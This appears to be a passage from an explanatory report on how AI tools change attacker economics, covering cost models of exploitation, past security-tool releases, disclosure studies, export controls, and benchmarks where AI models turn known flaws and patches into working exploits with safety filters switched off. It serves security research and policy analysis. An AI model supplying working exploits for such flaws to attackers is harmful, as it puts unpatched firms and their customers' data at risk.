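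AI tools have the same problem. According to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found 14 serious vulnerabilities in seven platforms for running AI workflows. Attackers could exploit the worst of them without logging in, yet several makers replied that their software was working as designed. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A firm that installs a flawed tool may give attackers a new way into its systems.

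A coding model can also write flaws into other programs. tl;dr sec summarizes a test by Greptile, a code review company, on 500 proposed changes written by Claude Code and 500 by its OpenAI rival, Codex. Each tool reviewed both sets and caught more of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own. A team that asks a model to check its own work will therefore tend to leave in the kinds of mistake the model makes most. Not all of these bugs were security flaws. The test is evidence that models add serious bugs, but not that they add more than programmers do, because it included no code written by people.

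Copying code can also spread old flaws. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, on AI-written versions of curl in the programming language Rust. In a little over three weeks, AI agents turned 185,000 lines of the original into 340,000 lines of Rust. Meanwhile, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and none of the copies has those fixes. The translation may have removed some of the flaws, but any that remain are now in a second program, whose users may never see the warning about the first.

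### Which tools create what

A debugger, a fuzzer or an exploit framework can reveal a flaw or provide a way to exploit it, but whoever wrote the program created the flaw. A new algorithm, whether devised by a person or a model, can make a sound encryption scheme weak by breaking it with less computation than the best earlier attack. A tool can add a flaw to ordinary software only by writing some of the code or becoming part of the system.

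A single AI model can create, find or exploit a vulnerability, depending on who uses it and for what. Tallyroom's maker might ask a model to write part of next year's version, and the code could contain a new flaw. A thief might ask the same model to write an exploit for the published flaw, which would not add a flaw to any copy of the program.

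## How does a lower cost of exploitation turn into more attacks?

A thief who gets a model to write a Tallyroom exploit no longer has to pay a specialist. Researchers have studied the economics of such savings since the early 2000s, and their basic rule is that people attack for money when they expect to take in more than the attack costs. If the cost falls, some attacks that would have lost money become profitable, including attacks on flaws that have been public for months.

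### Why most vulnerable machines escape

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used this rule to explain why most people ignore most security advice and still escape harm. Security textbooks often assumed an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that there are too few attackers for this to be true of everybody. Even if two million people worked as cybercriminals, the two billion internet users of the time would outnumber them 1,000 to one. Attackers therefore have to choose, and a target is worth choosing only if

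expected gain − cost > 0

The gain is an average over all attempts, including failures. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He argues that if attacks were free, every profitable target would already be under continuous attack.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of an attacker who gets into a bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This occasionally works, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so hardly anyone exploits the weakness on a large scale.

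*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the payoff from one attack as pV − C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the target and C is the cost of the attack. A 10% chance of getting records worth $20,000 is worth $2,000, so the attack pays if it costs $1,500 but not if it costs $3,000. An attacker can raise p by spending more, but may still lose money if p rises too slowly. A good tool can both raise p and lower C.

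Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to firms much like Tallyroom's users, with old software and few security staff. They conclude that the cost of exploits and a shortage of skilled labor limit the number of attacks, while vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Delaying updates can be a reasonable risk for a firm, but only while attacking it is unprofitable.

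### Building an exploit once and using it many times

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He noted in a footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Thousands of firms run Tallyroom, so a thief can spread the cost over many of them. Because the flaw is already public, the thief also pays only to exploit it.

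Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the one-off cost into a simple model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

They note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Suppose a Tallyroom exploit costs $15,000 and works on all 3,000 servers a stranger can reach. The thief has to make $5 per server to break even. If an exploit at the same price worked on 3 million servers, half a cent per server would be enough. If a tool cuts the cost of the Tallyroom exploit to $1,000, the thief breaks even at 33 cents per server.

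A cheaper exploit therefore makes the most difference to software with few users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about the "long tail" of little-used programs, which attackers have mostly left alone because building and testing an exploit takes about the same work however many people use the program. The tool doesn't have to be very reliable. As Carlini and colleagues observe, an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value.

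The cost of each further victim matters too. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims raises its cost very little, as with spam. Other attacks take work for each victim, so their cost grows in proportion. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that people who carry out this second kind must pick unusually valuable victims, which is one reason most users never experience most attacks. If a Tallyroom thief had to spend an hour searching each firm's records by hand, a free exploit would still leave 3,000 hours of work. A tool that also did the searching could make the whole attack scalable.

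Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. With an unlimited supply of identical victims, their formula is:

value of the exploit = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) ÷ chance that one use exposes the exploit and leads to a patch

Suppose each attempted theft has a 50% chance of yielding $2,000 and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $50,000. Each attempt is then worth $1,000 − $500 = $500 on average. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect to make 20 attempts, so the exploit is worth $10,000. The thief would buy it for $1,000 but not for $15,000.

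The price of the exploit does not appear in the formula. It determines whether a thief starts, but once the thief has paid, it doesn't affect whether the next robbery is worth committing. In this model, a cheaper exploit adds thieves but gives those who would have attacked anyway no reason to rob more firms. Schechter and Smith were modeling flaws that nobody had reported. With a public flaw like Tallyroom's, the thefts end mainly because owners gradually install an existing patch.

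### The work-averse attacker

Even skilled attackers put off building new exploits. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) proposed that mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary computers, avoid work whenever they can. They started from an earlier finding that the risk of real attacks on the web came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases.

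In one model, building an exploit takes a large one-off effort, but continuing to use it takes almost none. The number of unpatched machines shrinks by the same fraction in each period, and the attacker keeps using the old exploit until it brings in too little. The attacker replaces it later if a new exploit would take more effort to build, and sooner if the new one would reach machines that the old one could not.

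Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They assembled about 2.3 million observations of one attack followed by another on similar machines, and checked whether both used the same vulnerability. They found that mass attackers usually rely on one exploit per version of a program and are slow to replace it. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

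The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the model predicted one exploit but attackers used two. The researchers compared the published code and found that the second exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the first, so it had taken almost no effort to make. Attackers used an exploit that they would not normally have bothered to build. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is the closest thing in the data to a test of what happens when exploits are easier to make.

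In the model, attackers exploit every available flaw in the special case where new exploits cost nothing. A tool that lowers the cost moves real attackers toward that case. But if attackers already have a reliable exploit for one version of a program, a second exploit that works on the same machines gives them no new victims, so it may add little risk even if it costs very little to develop.

The records date from 2013 or earlier and cover only Symantec's customers, and the model accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. Very few people may be able to write good exploits, or attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. A tool that writes exploits would help attackers if few people can write good ones, just as it would if they were merely avoiding work, but it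 would help much less if they can't find those suppliers.

Prices in a criminal market also suggest that cost holds attackers back. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian market, where he found 89 exploits on sale in 38 packages, advertised between 2010 and 2017. For 78 of the exploits, he could check whether Symantec had later seen them in large-scale attacks. His estimates imply that, other things being equal, exploits in a package that was twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of being seen in such attacks. Price may not be the cause of this correlation. Sellers might, for example, charge more for exploits that suit a few careful buyers, whose attacks Symantec would be less likely to see.

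Allodi's data also show that an attacker can pay only part of the one-off development cost, because renting spreads it across many customers. The median price of a stand-alone package was $3,000, but attackers could rent an exploit kit, a server with several exploits ready to use, for two or three weeks at a median price of $400.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Tallyroom's owners patch faster than in the original story. On the day the patch appears, 10,000 machines lack it, and the number halves every 30 days, so that after t days the number still unpatched is

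10,000 × 2^(−t/30)

Without the tool, a specialist needs 20 days to build an exploit, which is close to the average of about three weeks in 2017 research cited by Murphy and Stone. After 20 days, about 6,300 machines are still unpatched. With the tool, the exploit is ready in four hours, when about 9,960 machines are unpatched. The tool therefore puts 58% more machines at risk, even though the flaw is the same and owners patch at the same rate.

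A faster exploit matters less if owners are slow to patch. In the original story, 4,000 of the 10,000 firms had not patched after three months, which corresponds to the unpatched number halving about every 68 days. At that rate, about 8,200 machines would still be unpatched when the specialist's exploit was ready on day 20, and the tool would add only about 1,800. A faster exploit does the most harm to owners who patch within days or weeks, because they would have been safe by the time the specialist finished.

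The tool also affects how many people attack. Suppose that 100 criminal groups are interested in Tallyroom, and that their expected takings range evenly from $0 to $20,000, since some are better than others at selling bank details. An attack that costs $15,000 would be profitable for 25 of them. If the tool cuts the cost to $1,000, it would be profitable for 95.

The 70 new groups are less successful, expecting to steal $8,000 each on average, compared with $17,500 for the original 25. Total expected takings slightly more than double, from $437,500 to $997,500, while the number of groups nearly quadruples, so counting attackers would overstate the added harm.

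The result also depends heavily on the groups' expected takings being evenly spread. If 90 groups expected less than $1,000 and the other ten expected more than $15,000, the same fall in cost would add no attackers. The number a real tool adds depends on how many people have expected takings between the old cost and the new one. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, thinks there are many such people. He recalls the "script kiddies", novices who used other people's attack tools without understanding them, and says the number of potential attackers grew as such tools spread. He expects AI to increase it much further, but gives no figures.

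Now suppose somebody publishes a free, working exploit within four hours of the patch, and it is as easy to use as the tool. Attackers still have $1,000 of other expenses.

| Invented situation | Exploit ready | Machines still unpatched | Cost of an attack | Groups for whom it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public exploit, no tool | Day 20 | 6,300 | $15,000 | 25 |
| No public exploit, tool released | 4 hours | 9,960 | $1,000 | 95 |
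| Free public exploit, no tool | 4 hours | 9,960 | $1,000 | 95 |
| Free public exploit, tool released | 4 hours | 9,960 | $1,000 | 95 |

If a free exploit is already public, the tool changes neither the number of exposed machines nor the number of groups that attack. The people who say the tool adds little risk are then right about Tallyroom. The reason is the free exploit rather than public knowledge of the flaw, because the flaw was just as public in the situations where the tool made a large difference.

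### What the example leaves out

All 95 groups would compete for the same machines. *Small World*, a study of attackers who compete for a limited number of victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. The $997,500 is therefore too high, and some of the 95 groups would lose money and might give up. For the same reason, one cannot simply multiply the number of extra groups by the number of extra machines.

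The example also ignores the risk of arrest. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) lists the danger to the attacker as one of four things that determine a system's risk, along with the number of potential attackers, their incentive, and the effort an attack takes. In Schechter and Smith's model of automated theft, each extra victim makes it more likely that the thief is caught or loses all the loot. If every victim adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance and has the same amount to steal, the thief does best to stop at about 500 victims, even if the exploit is free and thousands of vulnerable machines remain.

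Murphy and Stone think that the threat of prosecution keeps attacks below the number that profit alone would predict, and that well-paid software jobs draw skilled people away from crime. A tool that replaces skill could make those jobs less effective at preventing attacks, because people who could never have got one could then attack.

An exploit is also only one of an attacker's expenses. Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. A mule is useful only once or twice. If thieves already have more passwords than mules, a tool that gets them more passwords will lead to more break-ins but not much more stolen money, though the firms they break into will still have lost their customers'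 data.

A capable AI model may lower these other costs as well. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking the cost of each stage of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks the risk from each of nine kinds of attack into the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed, and the damage they do. AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and none of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase. The estimates came from experts and from AI models standing in for experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

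Finally, owners may patch sooner when they hear of attacks, and they can use AI to defend themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a model of AI-enabled harm that sets defenders' gains to zero, so it treats the result as an upper bound. But it warns that the model may underestimate the volume of attacks, because fully automated attacks might no longer depend on the number of attackers.

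Most of these omissions make the example's figures too high, but it still does not follow that a tool that only lowers the cost of an attack adds little risk. In the example, cost was the only thing keeping 70 groups out. Lowering it adds little risk if attackers can already get an equally cheap exploit, if few of them have expected takings between the old cost and the new, or if another expense, such as recruiting mules, would keep the attack unprofitable anyway. Someone who thinks a particular tool is harmless has to show that at least one of these conditions holds, and the age of the flaw is not evidence for any of them.

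## What happened when earlier security tools were released?

Researchers have published powerful security tools for more than 30 years, often amid warnings of disaster, and the internet still works. People who expect a new tool to add little risk often cite this record. But criminals adopted some of those tools on a large scale, and hardly anyone measured how many attacks would have happened without them. The tools also differed a good deal in how much of an attacker's work they did.

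### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, on April 5, 1995. It checked computers over a network for weaknesses and reported what it found. US newspapers compared the release to handing out automatic weapons and rocket launchers, according to *Hackers Given Cyber Rocket Launchers* (2025). Two days before the release, CERT/CC published *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), which gave administrators information based on a test version.

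Skeptics thought the alarm was overdone, and they made nearly the same marginal-risk argument that people make today. They said that similar programs had been on the internet for years and that attackers already had their own tools, so administrators had the most to gain.

The predicted disaster did not follow SATAN's release. Newer scanners such as Nessus and SAINT replaced it, as Day in Tech History's *April 5, 1995* notes, and scanning one's own network became ordinary practice. However, a smaller rise in attacks could have gone unnoticed because the data were poor. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, point out that the only earlier estimates of attack frequency they knew of used data CERT had gathered in 1995. Those data left out any attack that the victim did not notice or did not report.

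SATAN also added a little risk of its own. CERT/CC later warned that it could disclose a password and that people had reported modified copies. But SATAN did not break into systems, so an intruder who used it to find a weakness in a server still needed a way to exploit that weakness.

### Metasploit and the quarrel over publishing tools

The programmer HD Moore first released Metasploit in 2003. It went further than SATAN by supplying working exploits. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as a reassuring precedent, but security professionals have never agreed about tools like this.

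Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, sets out both sides of the debate over releasing free security tools. Critics say the tools arm attackers and spare them the expense of developing their own. Supporters say defenders learn from them what to expect, testers stay up to date, and newcomers are drawn to a profession short of trained people.

People also have a similar disagreement about publishing the flaws themselves. Stewart and Cross (2013) describe two camps. One thinks full disclosure lets owners protect themselves and forces makers to repair flaws they might otherwise dismiss as hypothetical. The other wants researchers to tell the maker privately and wait for an update, because attackers can read a public announcement too.

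Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, thought that neither side of the argument about tools had much evidence, and he tried to gather some. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he compared the code of 80 public projects with thousands of malware samples that analysts had already linked to particular groups. He then added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports.

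He found users at every level of skill. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove incriminating traces. Many criminals could adapt what they copied, and the most capable groups, often state-sponsored, built public code into their own tools.

Like MITRE's catalogue, the map shows which groups adopted which tools but not what they would have done without them, so it does not isolate the effect of a tool, an exploit or disclosure. For example, a group called Turla had used Metasploit for two years to get into its targets' systems. Litvak says this was because a generic tool leaves no clue to who is attacking, so Turla may have gained anonymity but few extra victims. Criminal groups have less money to build their own tools, so they probably gain more, but the map does not distinguish between the two kinds of user.

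Public code can also make attackers easier to detect. Litvak showed that defenders can write detection rules for code that many attackers share. He remained undecided about whether publishing such code is ethical, but he had doubts about the larger frameworks, which supply most of what an intruder needs.

### Fuzzers and Ghidra

Large-scale fuzzing is probably the best precedent for optimism about releasing such tools, since OSS-Fuzz has helped people fix thousands of flaws. It succeeded in large part because Google paid for the computing and reported errors privately, so projects usually had a chance to repair a flaw before outsiders heard of it. Fuzzers that only attackers could afford to run would have had a very different record. Fuzzers also leave attackers with much of the work, since someone still has to determine whether a crash can be exploited.

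The US National Security Agency (NSA) released its reverse-engineering tool, Ghidra, for free in March 2019. Such a tool turns a finished program back into something closer to the code its programmers wrote. Analysts use it to learn what malware does, and an exploit writer can use it to study a patch. Commercial tools of similar power cost thousands of dollars at the time. Some of the early suspicion was about whether the NSA had hidden a back door in Ghidra, rather than about what criminals might do with it.

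A specialist who wanted to attack Tallyroom could use Ghidra to save the price of a license and perhaps some time. The thief who cannot read code would get nothing from it. No notorious attack has been linked to Ghidra, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people study a program with Ghidra on their own computers and the attack they eventually make carries no sign of it. Litvak's method, which looked for shared code inside malware, would have missed Ghidra's use.

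### Cobalt Strike

There is far more evidence about Cobalt Strike, a commercial product first released in 2012 that testers use to imitate an intruder inside a network. Criminals use pirated copies. The security company Proofpoint counted 161% more attacks with it in 2020 than in 2019, though CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude* (2021) notes that the company would not give the underlying numbers. Recorded Future (2021) cites an estimate by Cisco Talos that 66% of ransomware attacks in the last quarter of 2020 involved the tool.

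In 2021 attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom, and over 100,000 people were forced offline.

Some of the gangs could have used another tool, at more expense or with less success, so the 66% share does not mean that two-thirds of the attacks would have failed without Cobalt Strike. The closest thing to an experiment is the joint effort to take the tool away from them, which Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, began in 2023. In a 2024 police operation, the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software in 27 countries and had 593 taken down within a week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

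Fortra counted copies rather than attacks, so some criminals may have switched to other tools. Even so, the crackdown is evidence that people can partly reverse a tool's spread. Cobalt Strike is normally run from servers on the internet, which helped because investigators can find those servers and hosting companies can shut them down. Investigators would have nothing similar to look for if an attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

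Cobalt Strike is also only a partial precedent for Tallyroom, because it is mainly used after a break-in. It made the rest of an intrusion easier, which matters if an exploit is only part of what an attacker needs.

### What happens to attacks when a flaw becomes public

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosing flaws better than the effects of releasing tools. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe their 2012 study of records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They searched the records for malicious files that exploited known flaws and that people had downloaded before those flaws were public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days.

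The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely reason is that other malware authors reused exploits that had already worked.

Somebody had a working exploit for each of the 18 flaws from the start, yet attacks before disclosure were far below their maximum. This is strong evidence against assuming that all attackers can exploit a flaw because some can. But the study only compares attacks before and after disclosure, with no control group. Disclosure also came with technical descriptions, patches and captured exploits, so the increase reflects all of them together, not disclosure alone. The study also does not measure the effect of releasing a tool.

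Arora and colleagues had a control group, but much less data. They used 14 honeypots, computers set up only to attract attacks, and counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared flaws that became public with others that stayed secret over the same period. Disclosing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, with a standard error of 0.33. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 per computer per day.

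Patches seemed to help attackers as well. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that a patch contains information an attacker can use. The estimates are fragile, because only 44 of the flaws were attacked, and patches were associated with more attacks in one regression but fewer in another.

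Of these studies, theirs comes closest to isolating the effect of disclosure. They also included a variable for whether an exploit was available, and found no significant effect. That result doesn't show that public exploits are harmless, because once the regression accounted for its other variables, the estimate depended on a single vulnerability.

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers announced publicly right away with flaws that they first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate announcement brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham's earlier analysis of 960 clients of one security provider, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack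 Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate announcement.

The attacks also ended sooner. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate disclosure also speeds up defenses, so attackers give up earlier. They decline to conclude that private reporting is better. Every flaw in the comparison eventually became public, so the result isolates the effect of how the flaws were disclosed. Even if the total number of attacks is unchanged, they may do more harm if they reach more firms, because more firms may then suffer a first break-in, which is often the one in which they lose their customers' data.

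### How much difference a ready-made exploit makes

Tallyroom's flaw is already public, so evidence about exploits matters more here than evidence about disclosure. Few public flaws get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 vulnerabilities against two common collections of exploit code. Only 3,164 had a public exploit during the six years studied, and about 4.1% got one within a year. Half of those exploits were out within two days, but a few took so long that the average was 91 days.

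Householder and colleagues counted published exploits rather than attacks, so their figures give a baseline but don't isolate any effect. Most known flaws have no published exploit for an attacker to download, and if none has appeared after three months, as with Tallyroom, none may ever appear. Some of the 96% of flaws without a published exploit may not have been worth the effort of exploiting, and the count leaves out exploits that criminals keep private.

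The best evidence on whether exploits lead to attacks comes from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which the research firm Cyentia Institute prepared from Kenna's data. Of nearly 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had been exploited in real attacks, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had exploited about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code, compared with about 2.6% of the rest.

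Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity, at six times as many organizations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine, the difference was nearly 30-fold. But about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, which offers some support to the other side, since many attackers manage without it.

These figures cover exploits rather than disclosure or tools, and they show a correlation without establishing that publishing an exploit multiplies attacks by 15. People prefer to write exploits for popular software with serious flaws, and attackers prefer the same targets, so much of the difference might exist even if nobody published anything. Public code may also make attacks easier to detect and count. The analysts tested a version of that explanation, but they compared exploits published before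 a patch with exploits published after it, which is a different comparison. Kenna also sold a service that tells companies which flaws to fix first, so it stood to benefit from a finding that some flaws are far more dangerous than others.

The comparison of timing has fewer of these problems because every flaw in it had public exploit code. When the code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Owners did not patch any faster. They took 63 days on average, compared with 53 when the patch came first. This is hard to reconcile with Ransbotham and Mitra's view that openness speeds up defense. But they studied announcements of flaws, most of which may have come without working code, and they inferred the faster defense from attackers' behavior instead of measuring it.

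### Why export controls leave out debuggers

Governments have also tried to separate dangerous software from ordinary tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, after proposals from France and the United Kingdom, they added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items.

*“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) quotes the definition of intrusion software, which covers software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either take or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. A note excludes hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, so Ghidra would be excluded.

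The members controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement explain that every instance of such software is different, and that if it were controlled, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might be breaking the law. The target was commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police. According to Just Security, the drafters tried to distinguish such products from exploits, because a surveillance system takes much more investment to build.

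Researchers objected that the wording did not achieve this, because technology for "developing" intrusion software could include much of what one researcher tells another about a flaw. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes the loud protest that met the US Commerce Department's proposal for its own version of the rules in 2015. In joint comments on the proposal, EFF (2015) and others accepted that exported spyware had contributed to human rights abuses but warned that the rules would also affect important research and testing tools.

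Export controls usually classify a technology by what it can do, which avoids judging anyone's intentions. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, made the more basic objection that this approach fails for software. For example, a debugger's ordinary job includes changing how a running program behaves, so the drafters had to exempt debuggers by name. In 2017 the Arrangement's members also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

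The exclusion shows that governments thought controls on debuggers would do more harm than good, or at least did not want them. They did not base it on measurements of how many attacks debuggers make possible. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* points out that software in the public domain is exempt, so the controls are an even weaker guide to open releases. A free exploit on a public website can escape controls that apply to a commercial product.

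### Which precedent fits an AI model

No visible surge of attacks followed the release of general tools such as SATAN, fuzzers and Ghidra, which help people understand a system but leave them to do the rest of the work. Large numbers of criminals adopted Metasploit's ready-made exploit modules and Cobalt Strike, which carry out part of the attack. Some of this difference may exist only because attacks that use exploits are easier to detect, since an exploit leaves traces that a debugger does not. But we would also expect a difference if the work of exploiting a vulnerability stops many attackers.

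Like a debugger, an AI model is useful for a very wide range of legitimate work, but like Metasploit, it may also give a working exploit to someone who could not have written one. Metasploit contains only exploits that volunteers have chosen to contribute, while a capable model could in principle write one for any of the thousands of known flaws that have no public exploit.

People have also begun to combine AI models with the older tools. CyberStrikeAI, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025, uses an AI model to direct more than 100 existing security tools. SC Media's *AI didn’t reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it* (2026), a column by an executive at a security company, reports that researchers saw CyberStrikeAI running at 21 or more internet addresses over five weeks in early 2026. That is a small number, and the column gives no figure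 for how many of the operators could have used the tools without help.

Which precedent applies to Tallyroom depends on what the thief gets from the model. If the model only explains the maker's advisory more clearly, releasing it is like releasing Ghidra, and the thief still needs a specialist. If it reliably produces a working exploit, releasing it is more like publishing a Metasploit module for Tallyroom, along with modules for many other programs that nobody had thought worth the effort of exploiting.

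## How much do AI models lower the cost of exploiting known flaws?

The thief who wants Tallyroom's records needs a working exploit, and several groups have tested whether AI models can write one. Researchers typically give a model an already disclosed or fixed flaw, let it work on an isolated copy of the software, and check whether its attack succeeds. In 2024, the best model they tried could write working exploits mostly for web applications. By October 2026, a model that anyone can download had written them for current versions of Firefox.

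### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten language models on 15 known flaws in open-source software. They set up each model as an agent that could use software tools and take many steps towards a goal, and gave it each flaw's public description. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

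Two established security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero, but this comparison is limited because Fang and colleagues used them as scanners, which look for flaws but do not exploit them unaided, and could not run them on some of the flaws.

Without the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. It still identified the right flaw a third of the time but usually failed to exploit it. So, at least for GPT-4, a published flaw was far easier to attack than an unpublished one.

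GPT-4 probably was not just repeating exploits from its training data, since it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after that data ended. But it could search the web during the test, so it may have found what other people had written about those flaws.

An average attempt by an AI model cost $3.52 and succeeded 40% of the time, or $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues guessed that an expert paid $50 an hour would need half an hour per flaw, which would cost $25. The saving was therefore small, about $16 per exploit, and it depends on an estimate of human work that nobody had timed.

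### Triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it

Many tests check whether a model can trigger a flaw but not whether it can go on to use that flaw in an attack. *CyberGym* (2025) tests models this way on 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.3 scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But triggering a flaw may only crash the program. If a thief crashed Tallyroom, its users would lose some working time but not their customers' bank details.

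*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder step of turning a known flaw into a working attack. It used 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to produce an attack that ran code without permission.

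Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, exploited 54, and the other four models each exploited 15 or fewer. The only open-weight model in the test, GLM 5.1, exploited four.

Those results come from software with its standard defenses turned off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with the defenses on, Mythos Preview exploited 45 flaws (5% of the full set) and GPT-5.5 exploited 21 (2%). These rates are a better guide to what would happen on a well-configured computer.

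In other ways the test may have been too hard. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when time ran out. With defenses off, the models together exploited 239 of the flaws, including those exploited in the longer runs.

The AI companies had also switched off their safety filters for this research, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get. GPT-5.5 did not exploit any flaws when OpenAI's usual filters were on.

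In 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in through a flaw nobody had pointed out to it, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases from their totals, though an attacker would have no reason to exclude them.

### From a patch to an exploit

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn a patch into an exploit. The tests used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models had no internet access and got three tries at each flaw. As in the ExploitGym tests, Anthropic's safeguards were off.

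On Firefox, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and turned eight into working exploits. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two. Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and again exploited eight, while no other model exploited any.

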